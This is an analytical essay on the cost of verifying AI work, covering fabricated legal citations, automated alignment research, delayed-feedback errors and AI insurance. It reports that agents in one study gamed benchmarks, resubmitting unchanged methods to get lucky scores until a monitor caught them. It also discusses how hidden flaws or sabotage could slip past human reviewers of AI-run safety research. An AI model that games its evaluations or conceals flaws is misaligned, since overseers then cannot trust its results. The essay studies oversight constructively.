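In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a New York trademark dispute, the defendant's lawyer filed a brief in June 2025 citing 60 cases, 14 of which didn't exist. According to Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026), he had found cases through an internet search and put the brief through three rounds of AI review. He never checked the citations himself, which would have been quick. An AI reviewer that doesn't look cases up can judge only whether a citation seems plausible, and invented citations usually seem plausible.

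Judge Katherine Polk Failla ordered him to explain. His response contained another false citation, and while the matter was pending he filed a proposed reply brief that cited another nonexistent case. In August 2025 he admitted under oath that he had relied on AI.

In February 2026 Failla found that he had acted in bad faith. She entered a default judgment, so his client lost the case without a trial. She wrote that she objected to his repeated refusal to verify the AI's output, not to the use of AI for legal research and writing. In October she ordered him to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs to the lawyer who had reported the fake citations.

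Looking up 60 cases at two minutes each takes about two hours, which would have cost $600 if the lawyer's time was worth $300 an hour. Even if he cared only about his own money, a chance of such a penalty above about 1.5% would have justified the check. His client, who lost the case, had much more at stake.

The lookup would have exposed all 14 invented cases, but not necessarily the misattributed quotations in the brief. Courts can be lenient when lawyers admit their mistakes. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) reports that in a separate Oregon case, a firm promptly admitted including two fake citations and took steps that satisfied the court.

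### Why lawyers skipped the lookup

Lack of time explains why a lawyer might not read 30 cases, which takes ten hours in the earlier example, but not why they wouldn't spend half an hour checking that the cases exist. Many of the first lawyers to face sanctions said they hadn't known AI could invent cases, or had thought it was like a legal database, according to *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026). A lawyer who believes the agent is a database sees no reason to check whether a case exists.

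That explanation has become less convincing as the problem has become better known. In an Illinois case described in Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply*, several lawyers at the firm, including the one who drafted the brief, had published articles warning about unverified AI output. She used ChatGPT anyway, and told the court she knew other partners would review her work. The lead lawyer said he didn't consider checking the cases part of his final review. The court fined the firm $50,000 and an individual lawyer $10,000. In a Kansas case, three lawyers signed AI-assisted briefs without checking them. Review by more than one person can therefore be weaker than it looks, because each may assume that someone else has checked the citations.

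Access to legal databases is another obstacle. Liu and colleagues note that commercial providers can charge up to $100 per query and that free databases are incomplete. In their test, 132 genuine citations were missing from CourtListener, a free US database. GPT-5 wrongly flagged a quarter of these as fake, and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged two-thirds. The same check is much easier in Canada, where a free public database covers judgments from all Canadian courts.

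Small firms may also have less help. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, examined 114 US cases involving lawyers and found that 90% of the firms were solo practices or had no more than 25 lawyers. She mentions heavy caseloads and a lack of support staff as likely pressures. But small firms make up much of the profession, so the 90% figure doesn't show how much more likely they are to submit such filings.

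*Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) is more optimistic, arguing that lawyers now check AI-written briefs because sanctions make skipping the check worse for them than doing it. Most lawyers may well do so, and sanctions orders would not show it, because lawyers who check carefully rarely appear in them. However, another court had already sanctioned the Illinois drafter over AI-generated citations.

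### What counts of caught cases measure

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher who teaches in Paris, keeps a worldwide database of these cases. He listed 1,522 at the end of May 2026. By 23 November he had identified 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools for the decline, and thinks there aren't that many cases, all things considered.

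The database can't show how often AI makes mistakes, because it doesn't count the filings in which AI made none. Suppose lawyers file 10,000 AI-assisted briefs in one year and 1% contain a fake case. The next year they file 30,000, and 0.5% contain one. The number of briefs with fake cases rises from 100 to 150, even though the error rate has halved.

Charlotin includes a case only when a court does more than mention the AI use in passing, and generally only when it has found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material. This leaves out errors that nobody noticed and errors that a lawyer caught before filing. Each case has the date of the decision, which can come long after the mistake. The *Flycatcher* brief and the default judgment were almost eight months apart, so a fall in decisions this year partly reflects what lawyers filed last year.

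The database probably misses more of the subtle errors. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports an analysis by the company LawDistrict of 3,609 documented errors, of which about 53% were invented citations, 26% misdescribed a real case and 20% were false quotations. Anyone with a legal database can discover in minutes that a case is invented, but someone has to read a real case to notice that a brief misdescribes it. Misdescribed cases could therefore be the larger problem even though courts catch fewer of them.

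### Who ends up paying for the check

When a lawyer doesn't check a brief, the other side's lawyers and the judge's staff have to. In April 2026, the chief judge of the Oregon Court of Appeals ordered the lawyers responsible for a brief with six fake citations to pay the $8,044.25 in legal fees that their opponent had spent responding to the brief and to the court's questions about it (Lagesen, 2026). That is about $1,340 per fake citation, or about 20 hours of work at $400 an hour.

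The fee award weakens the incentive Huang and colleagues describe to skip a check at somebody else's expense. A fine paid to the court also discourages carelessness, but it doesn't compensate the opponent. In another Oregon case, *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, the plaintiffs' briefs contained 15 fake cases and eight fabricated quotations, and the fines and fees came to about $110,000, according to the ABA Journal.

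Fee awards work only if someone catches the error and the person responsible can pay. LawDistrict found that 60% of the US cases involved people representing themselves. Many of them can't afford their own lawyer, let alone the other side's, and may not have access to a commercial database. Their mistakes still take up other people's time, and a large penalty might stop them from using AI.

Clients can sometimes recover money without going to court. According to press reports that Willison quotes, Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for a $440,000 report to the Australian government that contained errors, after admitting to using generative AI. A partial refund doesn't necessarily cover the time the client spent finding the errors or any losses from decisions based on them.

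No opponent looks for mistakes in private legal advice. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) examined 153 descriptions posted on Reddit of people using AI for legal problems, along with 5,341 responses from other users. A minority compared answers from several AI models, and some asked other Reddit users before acting. Most descriptions didn't mention checking. Some people may have checked without saying so, and Reddit users aren't typical of everyone who needs legal help.

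Comparing several models won't help if they all miss the same local rule. Paying a lawyer to review the answer is a better check, though it may cost nearly as much as asking the lawyer from the start. Someone who uses AI to write a will could save the fee and never learn of a mistake, because the will takes effect only after they die. Lawyers also face claims over errors like this, sometimes years after giving the advice.

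## Scientific and AI research

Readers can check some claims in a research paper in minutes, such as a total in a table, while experts argue about others for years. Two studies from the summer of 2026 suggest that this difference greatly affects how well AI agents perform. Both used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. In one, a computer scored every attempt, and the agents beat experienced researchers. In the other, the agents had no score to aim at, and experts rejected their papers.

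### Research with a score

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents look for ways to train bad behaviour out of small AI models. They picked ten behaviours that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, inventing facts and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the earlier results, proposed a training method, described it in a short paper and submitted the code to an AI monitor. If the monitor approved, the agent trained the model for about half an hour, a separate program scored the model, and the agent began another round.

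The score is the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method closes:

(score − baseline) / (perfect score − baseline).

If the untrained model answers honestly 40% of the time and the trained one 70%, the method closes half the gap to 100%. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents had to raise the geometric mean of the shares closed. A method that closes 90% of the gap on one benchmark and nothing on another therefore scores zero instead of 45%, the simple average of the two. The program also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's maths, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

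The agents' methods reduced all ten failures by varying amounts, though not necessarily to zero. The top method for each failure also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, which Anthropic highlights in its summary, the agents closed 85% of the gap and human researchers closed 20%.

The human figure comes from 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, who submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. Each researcher had up to eight hours. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On three of the seven, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's other abilities intact.

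But the researchers submitted their ideas once and never saw a score, while the agents improved theirs over roughly 150 scored attempts per failure. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat it as a direct comparison. Choosing the best of 150 noisy scores also overstates the agents' results. If all 150 methods were equally good and the scores had random errors with a standard deviation of three points, the best-scoring one would look about eight points better than it was.

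A researcher who could have tried 150 versions would probably have done better too. The agents could try that many because failures cost almost nothing and nobody had to read the 149 methods that lost. An agent costs about $4 an hour in model usage, so five of them running for 48 hours cost $960 plus the training, while one researcher's eight hours cost $1,200.

People had done much of the checking in advance by building the benchmarks. They needed several benchmarks for each failure, because optimising only one produced gains that didn't generalise. They also had to stop the agents from gaming the benchmarks. An AI monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in most of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the cheating attempts became a reported result, though Chen and colleagues say their agents weren't trying hard to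 avoid detection.

In another test, closer to real use, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version's alignment score was 65%, against 72% for the released version. That is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but the agent was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the score, so the gap on failures outside the audit could be much larger.

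An earlier version of the paper was called *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The new title is more accurate. Some failures have no benchmark because nobody has noticed them yet, and others may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which would make each attempt slow and expensive to score.

### Research without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers weren't public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage and a separate budget for computing. The researchers who wrote the original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

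One question was whether people can measure and control a model's "persona", its stable style of behaviour, by changing the numbers inside the model. The other was how to raise an alarm when a model that makes predictions from tables becomes less accurate on new data.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing servers, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote a script that reproduced every result. The authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early ideas, but they rejected both papers, scoring the persona paper 2 out of 6 and the alarm paper 1 out of 6.

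The agent working on the alarm tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, the reviewer, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". The agent then recommended an alarm that looks only at the model's predictions, which Nguyen thought largely repeated earlier work. This alarm beat two existing methods on artificial data, but on real data its accuracy score fell from 0.76 to 0.60, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

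The persona paper studied five traits, such as cheerfulness, that the agent seemed to have picked by hand. The agent trained models on text typical of a trait, then measured success mainly by counting words typical of that trait. The reviewer, David Africa, called this potentially circular, since a model trained on cheerful text will use cheerful words whether or not its personality has changed more broadly. The paper also lacked a comparison with a model trained on ordinary text, which would have shown how much of the change came from the extra training alone.

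Kirgis and colleagues say such reviews take days, even for experts who had already spent months on the same questions. That is a lot of time to spend on one draft, but little compared with doing the research. If the research takes 60 working days by hand, setting up the agent takes one day and the review takes two, delegation breaks even when 5% of the agent's papers are good enough. On these numbers, delegation failed to save time because of the quality of the papers, not the time needed to check them.

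Two rejections are weak evidence of how often agents would succeed, because an agent that succeeded 78% of the time would still fail twice in a row about 5% of the time. The reviewers also knew an AI system had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. They reran the alarm question with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same faults, but newer models have come out since.

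The calculation also assumes that a two-day review gives the right answer. Most reviewers know the question less well than these authors did. NeurIPS has twice had two committees independently judge the same papers, and they disagreed on about a quarter of them. A second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A firm or funder that relied on ordinary peer review to check an agent's research would therefore accept some bad papers and reject some good ones.

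The agents could get reviews from another AI model, but these did not lead them to rethink their research. The reviewer saw only the finished paper and never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. It identified many of the faults that the experts later raised but listed them beside minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats. One agent stopped seven hours before its deadline, just after another rejection, with more than half its budget unspent.

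If an AI reviewer could reliably tell good research from bad, it would provide the score that open-ended research lacks, and agents could improve a paper over 150 attempts as they did with the benchmarks. This experiment can't show whether an AI reviewer can do that, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record.

### Which parts of a paper are cheap to check

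The two rejected papers show that "checking the research" covers several very different jobs.

| Part of the research | How to check it | Main cost | In the agents' papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Run it | Computer time | It ran |
| Numbers | Repeat the analysis and compare | Mostly computer time | A script reproduced them |
| Data | Ask whether they represent the problem | An expert's time | Small, hand-picked or artificial |
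| Controls | Look for other explanations that nobody tested | An expert's time | No model trained on ordinary text |
| Interpretation | Ask whether the conclusion follows | An expert's time | "These signals failed" became "no signal can work" |
| Question | Ask whether the answer would matter | Judgement, sometimes years of waiting | Unclear what problem the persona method solved |

A computer can do most of the work in the first two rows, and a proof assistant can do the same for a theorem if somebody has written it in a formal language. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Kirgis et al., 2026) reports that agents are far better than they were two years ago on a benchmark that tests whether they can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. This ability is useful because people seldom have time to rerun other people's analyses, but both of the rejected papers would probably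 have passed such a test.

Missing controls are especially hard to spot, like a missing statute in a legal memo, because nothing on the page is wrong. The reader has to think of the experiment the agent should have run. A firm can make this easier by asking for the controls in advance, but then somebody has to know which ones matter, and working that out is part of the research.

In laboratory science, even the numbers are hard to check, because reproducing a result can mean repeating the experiment. Claims about who discovered something are harder to check. For example, a company might announce that its agent has discovered a new enzyme system, and a university group might reply that it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with the agent.

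The enzyme system could be real even if the agent was wrongly credited with discovering it. A laboratory can test what the enzymes do, but to work out what the agent contributed, reviewers would need to know what people had told it and what other scientists had already found. If the university group hadn't published its work, a literature search wouldn't reveal it. Such a dispute would matter for delegation because a firm that believes an agent made a discovery alone will expect it to make the next one without relying on four years of other people's work.

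### OpenAI's "research intern"

OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had built an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Under this definition, people still choose the questions and judge the answers.

*OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported that researchers were giving agents longer and more complex tasks, but that agents still rarely did high-level planning. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported in November that agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help.

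Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference (running a trained model). Programmers can test inference code for speed and correct output, so a task can be fairly easy to check but still too hard for the agent.

Help Net Security also reports that OpenAI's researchers were getting 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every eight hours of human work. If an agent-workday produced as much as a human workday, and checking it took 27% as long, as in GDPval, checking would take 6.7 of the researcher's eight hours and leave little time for anything else. An agent-workday may well produce less than a human workday, and much of the work may be scored automatically. If neither is true, the researchers must be checking less thoroughly than the GDPval graders did.

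Producing the work can be expensive too. At list prices, the median researcher who used coding agents was spending more than $600 a day on them by mid-August, and the top tenth more than $7,000. Udinmwen puts the highest spending at $23,000 a day, which would pay for about 150 hours of a researcher's time at the $150 hourly rate in Anthropic's study. Arguments about verification cost usually treat the agent's work as nearly free, which is wrong for the heaviest users.

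### Whether judging research is easier than doing it

Some people hope that AI systems will produce a breakthrough in AI safety (Fortune, 2026). People would then have to judge whether it was real. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI and now works at Anthropic, argued in 2022 that this is feasible because evaluating work is generally easier than producing it. Someone who couldn't design a phone can tell a good one from a bad one, and a reviewer spends hours or days on a paper that took months to write. If the same is true of safety research, people could supervise AI systems that do the research much faster than humans can.

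The alignment researcher John Wentworth objected that checking a solution isn't always easier than producing one. He thinks the intuition that it is comes from working on NP problems, which are roughly those whose solutions a computer can check quickly. People who spend their time on these problems come to expect easy checking, but the class is defined by it. His counterexample is the task of writing a computer program that eventually stops. Writing one is trivial, but no method can tell, for every possible program, whether it stops.

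Critics replied that someone who delegates work never has to judge every possible program, because they can ask for one that obviously stops and send back anything puzzling. The person delegating can also ask for evidence along with the result. For example, confirming that a huge number is the product of two 1,000-digit primes is impractical from the number alone but easy given the primes.

Where easily checked answers exist, a lab can require an agent to supply its code, raw data and the controls it ran, and reject any argument that reviewers can't follow. But some safety questions may have no simple answer, and a lab in a hurry may not want to send back the only result it has.

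The reply also assumes that bad work looks puzzling. A producer who wants a flawed result to pass will make it look simple, and only has to hide one flaw, while the checker has to look everywhere. Defenders of Leike's view suggest using other AI systems to search for flaws, because a specific reported flaw is often easy to confirm. For example, it is hard to tell whether a program has a security hole, but easy to test a specific attack. However, a search that finds no flaws doesn't show that the work has none, especially if the searcher shares the producer's blind spots or motives.

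Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that even without sabotage, automated safety research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. A lab would then be confident that its next model was safe when it wasn't. *The Verification Horizon* makes a related point about coding agents, that any check is only a proxy for what people want. An agent that learns from passing such checks may improve faster at producing work that looks right than at producing work that is right.

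Small error rates also add up. Suppose 1% of the results that reviewers accept are wrong, and a judgement that a model is safe depends on 100 accepted results. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 are right is only 37%. Reviews could therefore be too unreliable for this purpose even if Leike is correct that reviewing is much easier than research.

The rejected papers support Leike up to a point, since experts needed days to judge work that had taken people months. But those papers were easy to reject. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to mislead, and the agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Wentworth worries about papers that look good but are wrong. A better test would give experts a mix of sound papers and papers with one carefully hidden flaw, and measure how many flaws they find and how long it takes. It should include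 reviewers who haven't spent months on the question, because a lab that hands its research to AI systems will have fewer and fewer people who have.

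## Work whose errors show only months or years later

Experts can reject a bad research paper within days, but in some other kinds of work nobody can spot a mistake that early, because the facts that would expose it don't exist yet. A firm that hires the wrong person finds out over the following year. An investment may take five years to fail, and a software design may work well until somebody tries to add the tenth feature. A reviewer can confirm on the first day that the CV is genuine, the sums add up and the program runs, but the decision can still be wrong. Florida's for-profit juvenile facilities looked like good value until researchers counted how many people reoffended after release.

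### Where the delay belongs

In the model of Catalini and colleagues, the cost to verify a task equals the expert's wage times the feedback delay, divided by the expert's experience. The delay ranges from milliseconds for a compiler error to years for a venture capital investment. Taken literally, the formula counts waiting as work. Suppose an expert paid $100 an hour spends three hours reviewing each of two plans, and mistakes surface after a month in the first and after a year in the second. The formula makes the second plan twelve times as expensive to verify, although the expert is paid $300 for each review.

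The economists count "the duration of liability during which an error remains undetected" as part of verification. An investor who approves a deal has to answer for it for years and will want payment for that, even if reading the documents took an afternoon. This fairly describes what people charge, but a fee for carrying a risk should depend on how likely and how large the loss is, and the formula includes neither.

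Delay fits better in the other parts of the break-even calculation. It can raise the cost of an error that the check misses. A pricing mistake that loses $100 a month has cost $100 if it is found after one month and $1,200 if it is found after twelve, though a wrong date in an archive does no more harm in its second year than in its first. Delay also makes a check at delivery less likely to find the error, however long the check lasts. And it keeps the firm from learning how often the agent is wrong, which the firm needs to know to decide how much checking is worthwhile.

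If the delay before errors appear counts as checking time, delegating this work is hardly ever worthwhile. If it counts toward the harm from missed errors, delegation is worthwhile whenever errors are rare or minor enough. Catalini and colleagues call most such fields "economically unverifiable", but this also applies to human work and so changes the comparison with doing the work by hand, since managers who hire and plan without AI learn of their mistakes just as late.

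Dividing by experience is more convincing, because a veteran engineer can often see that a design will cause trouble long before it does. But slow feedback makes such experience hard to acquire. A recruiter learns only a year later how each hire turned out, and never learns how the rejected candidates would have done.

### Twelve months of unseen faults

The stronger worry is that an agent produces more work, so more faults build up before any are found. Suppose an agent produces 100 results a month, 5% of them are faulty, and faults surface after 12 months. When the first faults appear, 1,200 results are in use and about 60 are faulty, but the firm knows of only five. Even if it stops using the agent that day, the other 55 will surface over the next 11 months, unless the first five share a cause that the firm can search for. A person who produced ten results a month at the same fault rate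 would have left six faults. The number of hidden faults is the number of faulty results produced each month multiplied by the delay in months.

Delegation can still save time overall. If each result takes ten hours by hand and one hour with the agent, the firm saves 900 hours a month on 100 results. If five of those results are faulty, the firm still saves time as long as the average fault wastes less than 180 hours. If people would have made three faults in the same 100 results, the agent adds only two, and the limit rises to 450 hours.

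The trouble is that the firm doesn't know the 5%. Here is the first year if each fault wastes 50 hours, ignoring the faults people would have made:

| | 5% of results faulty | 40% of results faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Hours saved during the year | 10,800 | 10,800 |
| Hours lost later to faults | 3,000 | 24,000 |
| Net result | 7,800 saved | 13,200 lost |

The two agents look identical for that whole year. Sampling doesn't help either. A sample of 100 items with no errors puts the error rate below about 3% only if somebody can tell whether each item is right, and here nobody can until the item is a year old.

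### What happened to projects that adopted Cursor

Software is a good place to look for late effects because version control records the date of every change. In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He, Miller and colleagues (2025) studied 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. They dated each adoption by the first Cursor settings file in the project's history. They compared these projects with 1,380 that never adopted Cursor, matched on programming language and earlier activity. Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the comparison projects' change from the adopters' change over the same months, so that trends common to both groups cancel out.

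In the first month, Cursor adopters added three to five times as much code as they otherwise would have. The gain had vanished after two months, so a manager who judged Cursor after four weeks would have overestimated its benefit. Warnings from a tool that scans code for likely problems rose by an average of 30%, and complexity, a measure of how hard the code is to follow, rose by 42%. Both increases persisted.

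The messier code probably explains only part of the slowdown. He et al. find that rising complexity and warnings tend to precede slower progress, but complexity would have had to increase about threefold to cancel the gain from Cursor. They think many developers also got frustrated and stopped using it. Most of the extra warnings came from having more code, but complexity was still about 9% higher than in comparable projects after allowing for size.

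The comparison projects may have used other AI tools. The data end in August 2025, so they describe agents that are now old. Neither measure counts actual faults, and complicated code can run correctly for years.

### Newer evidence on maintaining agents' code

Research from 2026 on what happens to agents' code after a team merges it is inconclusive. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tracked 854,139 lines in 215 projects and analysed them in 88 ways. Code from agents that developers supervise, mostly GitHub Copilot, tended to stay unmodified for longer than human code. For Devin, an agent that works more independently, 15 of 22 analyses across projects showed its code being changed sooner. When the researchers allowed for lines in one project tending to change together, only three analyses still showed this, no more than when they shuffled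 the labels at random.

It isn't clearly a good sign when code lasts a long time, either. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) found that files created by agents get less maintenance than those created by humans, but notes that this may be because developers avoid code they don't understand or because nobody is running it. Agents did only about 17% of the maintenance on the files they created. If people do most of the rest, some of the labour that delegation saves comes back later.

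A more direct sign of late errors is how often developers fix defects. According to Rahman and colleagues, *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) found that lines written by agents were replaced at about the same overall rate as lines written by humans, but received defect fixes about 1.5 times as often. When Rahman's team applied the same design to their own data, the defect-fix result depended on how they decided which changes were fixes.

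Experiments avoid some of these problems. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) removed working functions from programs and had agents rewrite them, keeping only rewrites that passed the existing tests. Agents then attempted a further task, starting from either the rewrite or the original human code. Across four models and four benchmarks, they usually did worse when they started from the rewrite, by up to 13.1 percentage points.

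Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, gave agents three changes to make in a row. On the second and third changes, the agents' success rate was 5.6 points lower when they built on their own earlier work than when they built on the developers'. Two-thirds of the agents' own earlier programs already failed tests for the previous changes, which the agents had never seen. The gap disappeared when the earlier program passed all of those tests and the next task wasn't already done.

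So many problems that seem to arise late may be early errors that better tests would have caught on the first day. Patel's team found a gap even in code that passed its tests, so this probably doesn't explain all of them. Both experiments cover only one or two later changes, all made by agents, while people maintain real programs for years.

### Early signs and small commitments

When nobody can check the result itself, a firm can look for an earlier sign that tends to accompany it. If such a sign exposed half of the faults in the example after three months instead of twelve, the number of hidden faults would settle at about 38 instead of 60.

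Early signs of later trouble are hard to find. Patel and colleagues found that complexity and other standard measures of code mostly didn't explain which rewrites caused problems later. Small differences in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors were better predictors. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) counted 484,366 problems introduced by AI-written changes, and 89.3% were "code smells", such as a function that accepts a value it never uses. Code smells are easy to count on the day of delivery, but many may never cause any harm.

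An early sign of quality can also become unreliable once an agent optimizes for it. Catalini and colleagues expect agents in fields where errors surface slowly to produce good quarterly figures and persuasive arguments while the real failure builds up unnoticed. They compare this with the complex mortgage securities that banks sold before the 2008 crash.

A firm can also commit in stages. The firm in the example could give the agent ten tasks a month for the first year instead of a hundred. It would then lose about 1,300 hours instead of 13,200 if 40% of the results are faulty, and save 780 hours instead of 7,800 if only 5% are. On average, starting small is better in that first year only if the firm thinks there is more than about a 37% chance that the agent's fault rate is 40%. A cautious firm would start small at lower odds, because a loss of 13,200 hours might ruin it.

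Staging is slow because each stage has to last as long as the delay before errors show, so three stages in this example would take three years. Some decisions, such as mergers, also can't be tried on a small scale first, the way a company can try a new supplier with one order.

A firm can also audit how the agent worked. Catalini and colleagues suggest keeping tamper-proof records of which model ran, what data and tools it used, and who approved each step. For a hiring recommendation, a firm could use such a record to check that the agent didn't use a forbidden field like age, but not whether it weighed the applications sensibly, and slow feedback keeps people from learning which ways of weighing them lead to good hires.

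### Judging a forecaster by its record

When nobody can yet judge a piece of work, it may be possible to judge the agent by its track record. This method suits forecasting unusually well, because a forecast is a number and the question has a date on which everyone learns the answer. A single forecast is still almost impossible to grade, since an agent that gives an event a 70% chance may have been right even if the event doesn't happen. Over 100 such forecasts, though, about 70 of the events should happen, give or take nine. If an agent's "70%" events happen only 60% of the time, 100 questions will probably be enough to show it. Telling 70% from 65% takes more than 300.

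AI systems now look very good by this method. On 5 September 2026 one became the first AI to win the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. A July analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute had suggested that AI systems were level with superforecasters, the most accurate human forecasters, on the institute's own questions.

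The Cup's questions all had to resolve within the season, and forecasts generally get worse the further ahead they look, so three months of good forecasts are weak evidence about a five-year plan. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead did about as well as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) also describes tournament results as "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions". Its author works with Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasters, and so has no obvious reason to play them down.

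Someone choosing a strategy needs to know what will happen if the firm does one thing instead of another. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts consulted for the article expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind the top humans on conditional questions.

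Customers are already buying AI forecasts. Hedge funds are the quickest buyers, and the forecasting company Mantic supplies a large American company with scenarios for how regulation might develop, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*. A hedge fund will usually know fairly soon whether the forecasts made money, but the company planning around regulation may wait years to learn whether its scenarios were accurate.

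### When the model changes before the record is ready

A human fund manager with ten good years is still the same person in the eleventh, but AI providers release new models every few months. Suppose the firm in the example switches to a new model every four months. The first faults surface in month 13 and come from the first model, but the firm is already using the fourth. However long the firm keeps records, its evidence will always be about a model it replaced months earlier.

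New models are usually better, so an old record is often too pessimistic. Metaculus (2026) said in February that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. That assessment was badly out of date by the summer. But models can also get worse at a particular job. ChatGPT's rate of fake legal citations, for example, rose between versions.

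Forecasting companies can test a new model without waiting for future events by giving it only the information available before some past event, asking for a forecast, and comparing the forecast with what happened. A year's record then takes days to build. The test has to exclude anything the model learned in training about the outcome, and a developer who keeps adjusting the system on the same old questions will end up with an inflated score.

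Testing a new model on past cases also works only where the outcome doesn't depend on the answer. An election result is the same whatever the model predicts. But if a new model recommends a different job candidate from the one the firm hired last year, the firm knows how its own choice worked out but not how the other person would have done. The same goes for a software design that nobody built. A new model therefore mostly starts without a track record in hiring, design and strategy.

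### Warranties and insurance

A firm that can't find out whether work is right can pay someone else to bear the loss if it's wrong. Catalini and colleagues expect this to become a large business, in which AI companies compete on the results they are willing to guarantee. The price of a guarantee would also help buyers judge an agent's reliability, because a seller who knows its agent is unreliable would have to charge more.

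The market for AI insurance is young. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* says that since 2018 the reinsurer Munich Re has offered aiSure, a warranty that pays if a model's accuracy falls below an agreed threshold. Fortune (2025) describes the startup AIUC, which combines a safety standard, independent audits that try to make agents fail, and insurance priced according to how safe the system is. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* reports that other insurers have moved from not mentioning AI in their policies to either covering it explicitly or excluding it.

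Slow feedback makes insurance hard to price. Suppose an insurer looks at the firm's first 100 results after a year and finds five faulty, each of which cost $2,000. The true fault rate is probably between 2% and 11%, so a fair premium is between $40 and $220 per result. A cautious insurer will charge near the top of that range. By the time the insurer has this data, the firm has changed models. Many customers also use the same few models, so one bad update could produce claims from many of them at once.

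The terms of the cover matter even more. Armilla, which sells AI cover through the Lloyd's market in London, developed a policy for chatbot errors that would pay if the chatbot performed well below expectations, according to The Decoder's *Lloyd's insurers launch first AI chatbot error policies*. Like aiSure, the policy requires an agreed way to measure performance, so it is easiest to buy where somebody can already check the work. The length of the cover can also be a problem. A one-year policy that pays only for claims made during that year would cover none of the faults in the example, because the first one surfaces in month 13.

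Armilla's *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance* covers financial losses that model errors cause to third parties. The policy may pay if an agent's bad advice harms a customer who sues, but if the agent recommends the wrong factory site and the firm builds there, the firm bears the loss.

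## What data on AI use say about checking costs

If people take slow feedback into account, they should delegate work such as hiring to AI systems less often than work they can check in minutes.

Given the break-even condition, we would expect people to delegate more of the tasks with a low V/H, the checking time as a share of the manual time. This assumes that AI systems do the tasks being compared equally well and that mistakes in them do equal damage.

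Any test of whether people delegate more of the tasks that are easy to check has to account for how well AI does each task. Suppose 40 of 100 tasks are easy to check, and AI does 30 of those well but only 15 of the other 60. If people delegate 60% of the tasks that AI does well and 10% of the rest, without considering how easy they are to check, they will still delegate 47.5% of the easy-to-check tasks and 22.5% of the others.

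The prediction also depends on people knowing when delegation saves time. The developers in METR's first trial badly misjudged how much AI affected their speed, so heavy use of AI on a task doesn't show that delegating it saves time.

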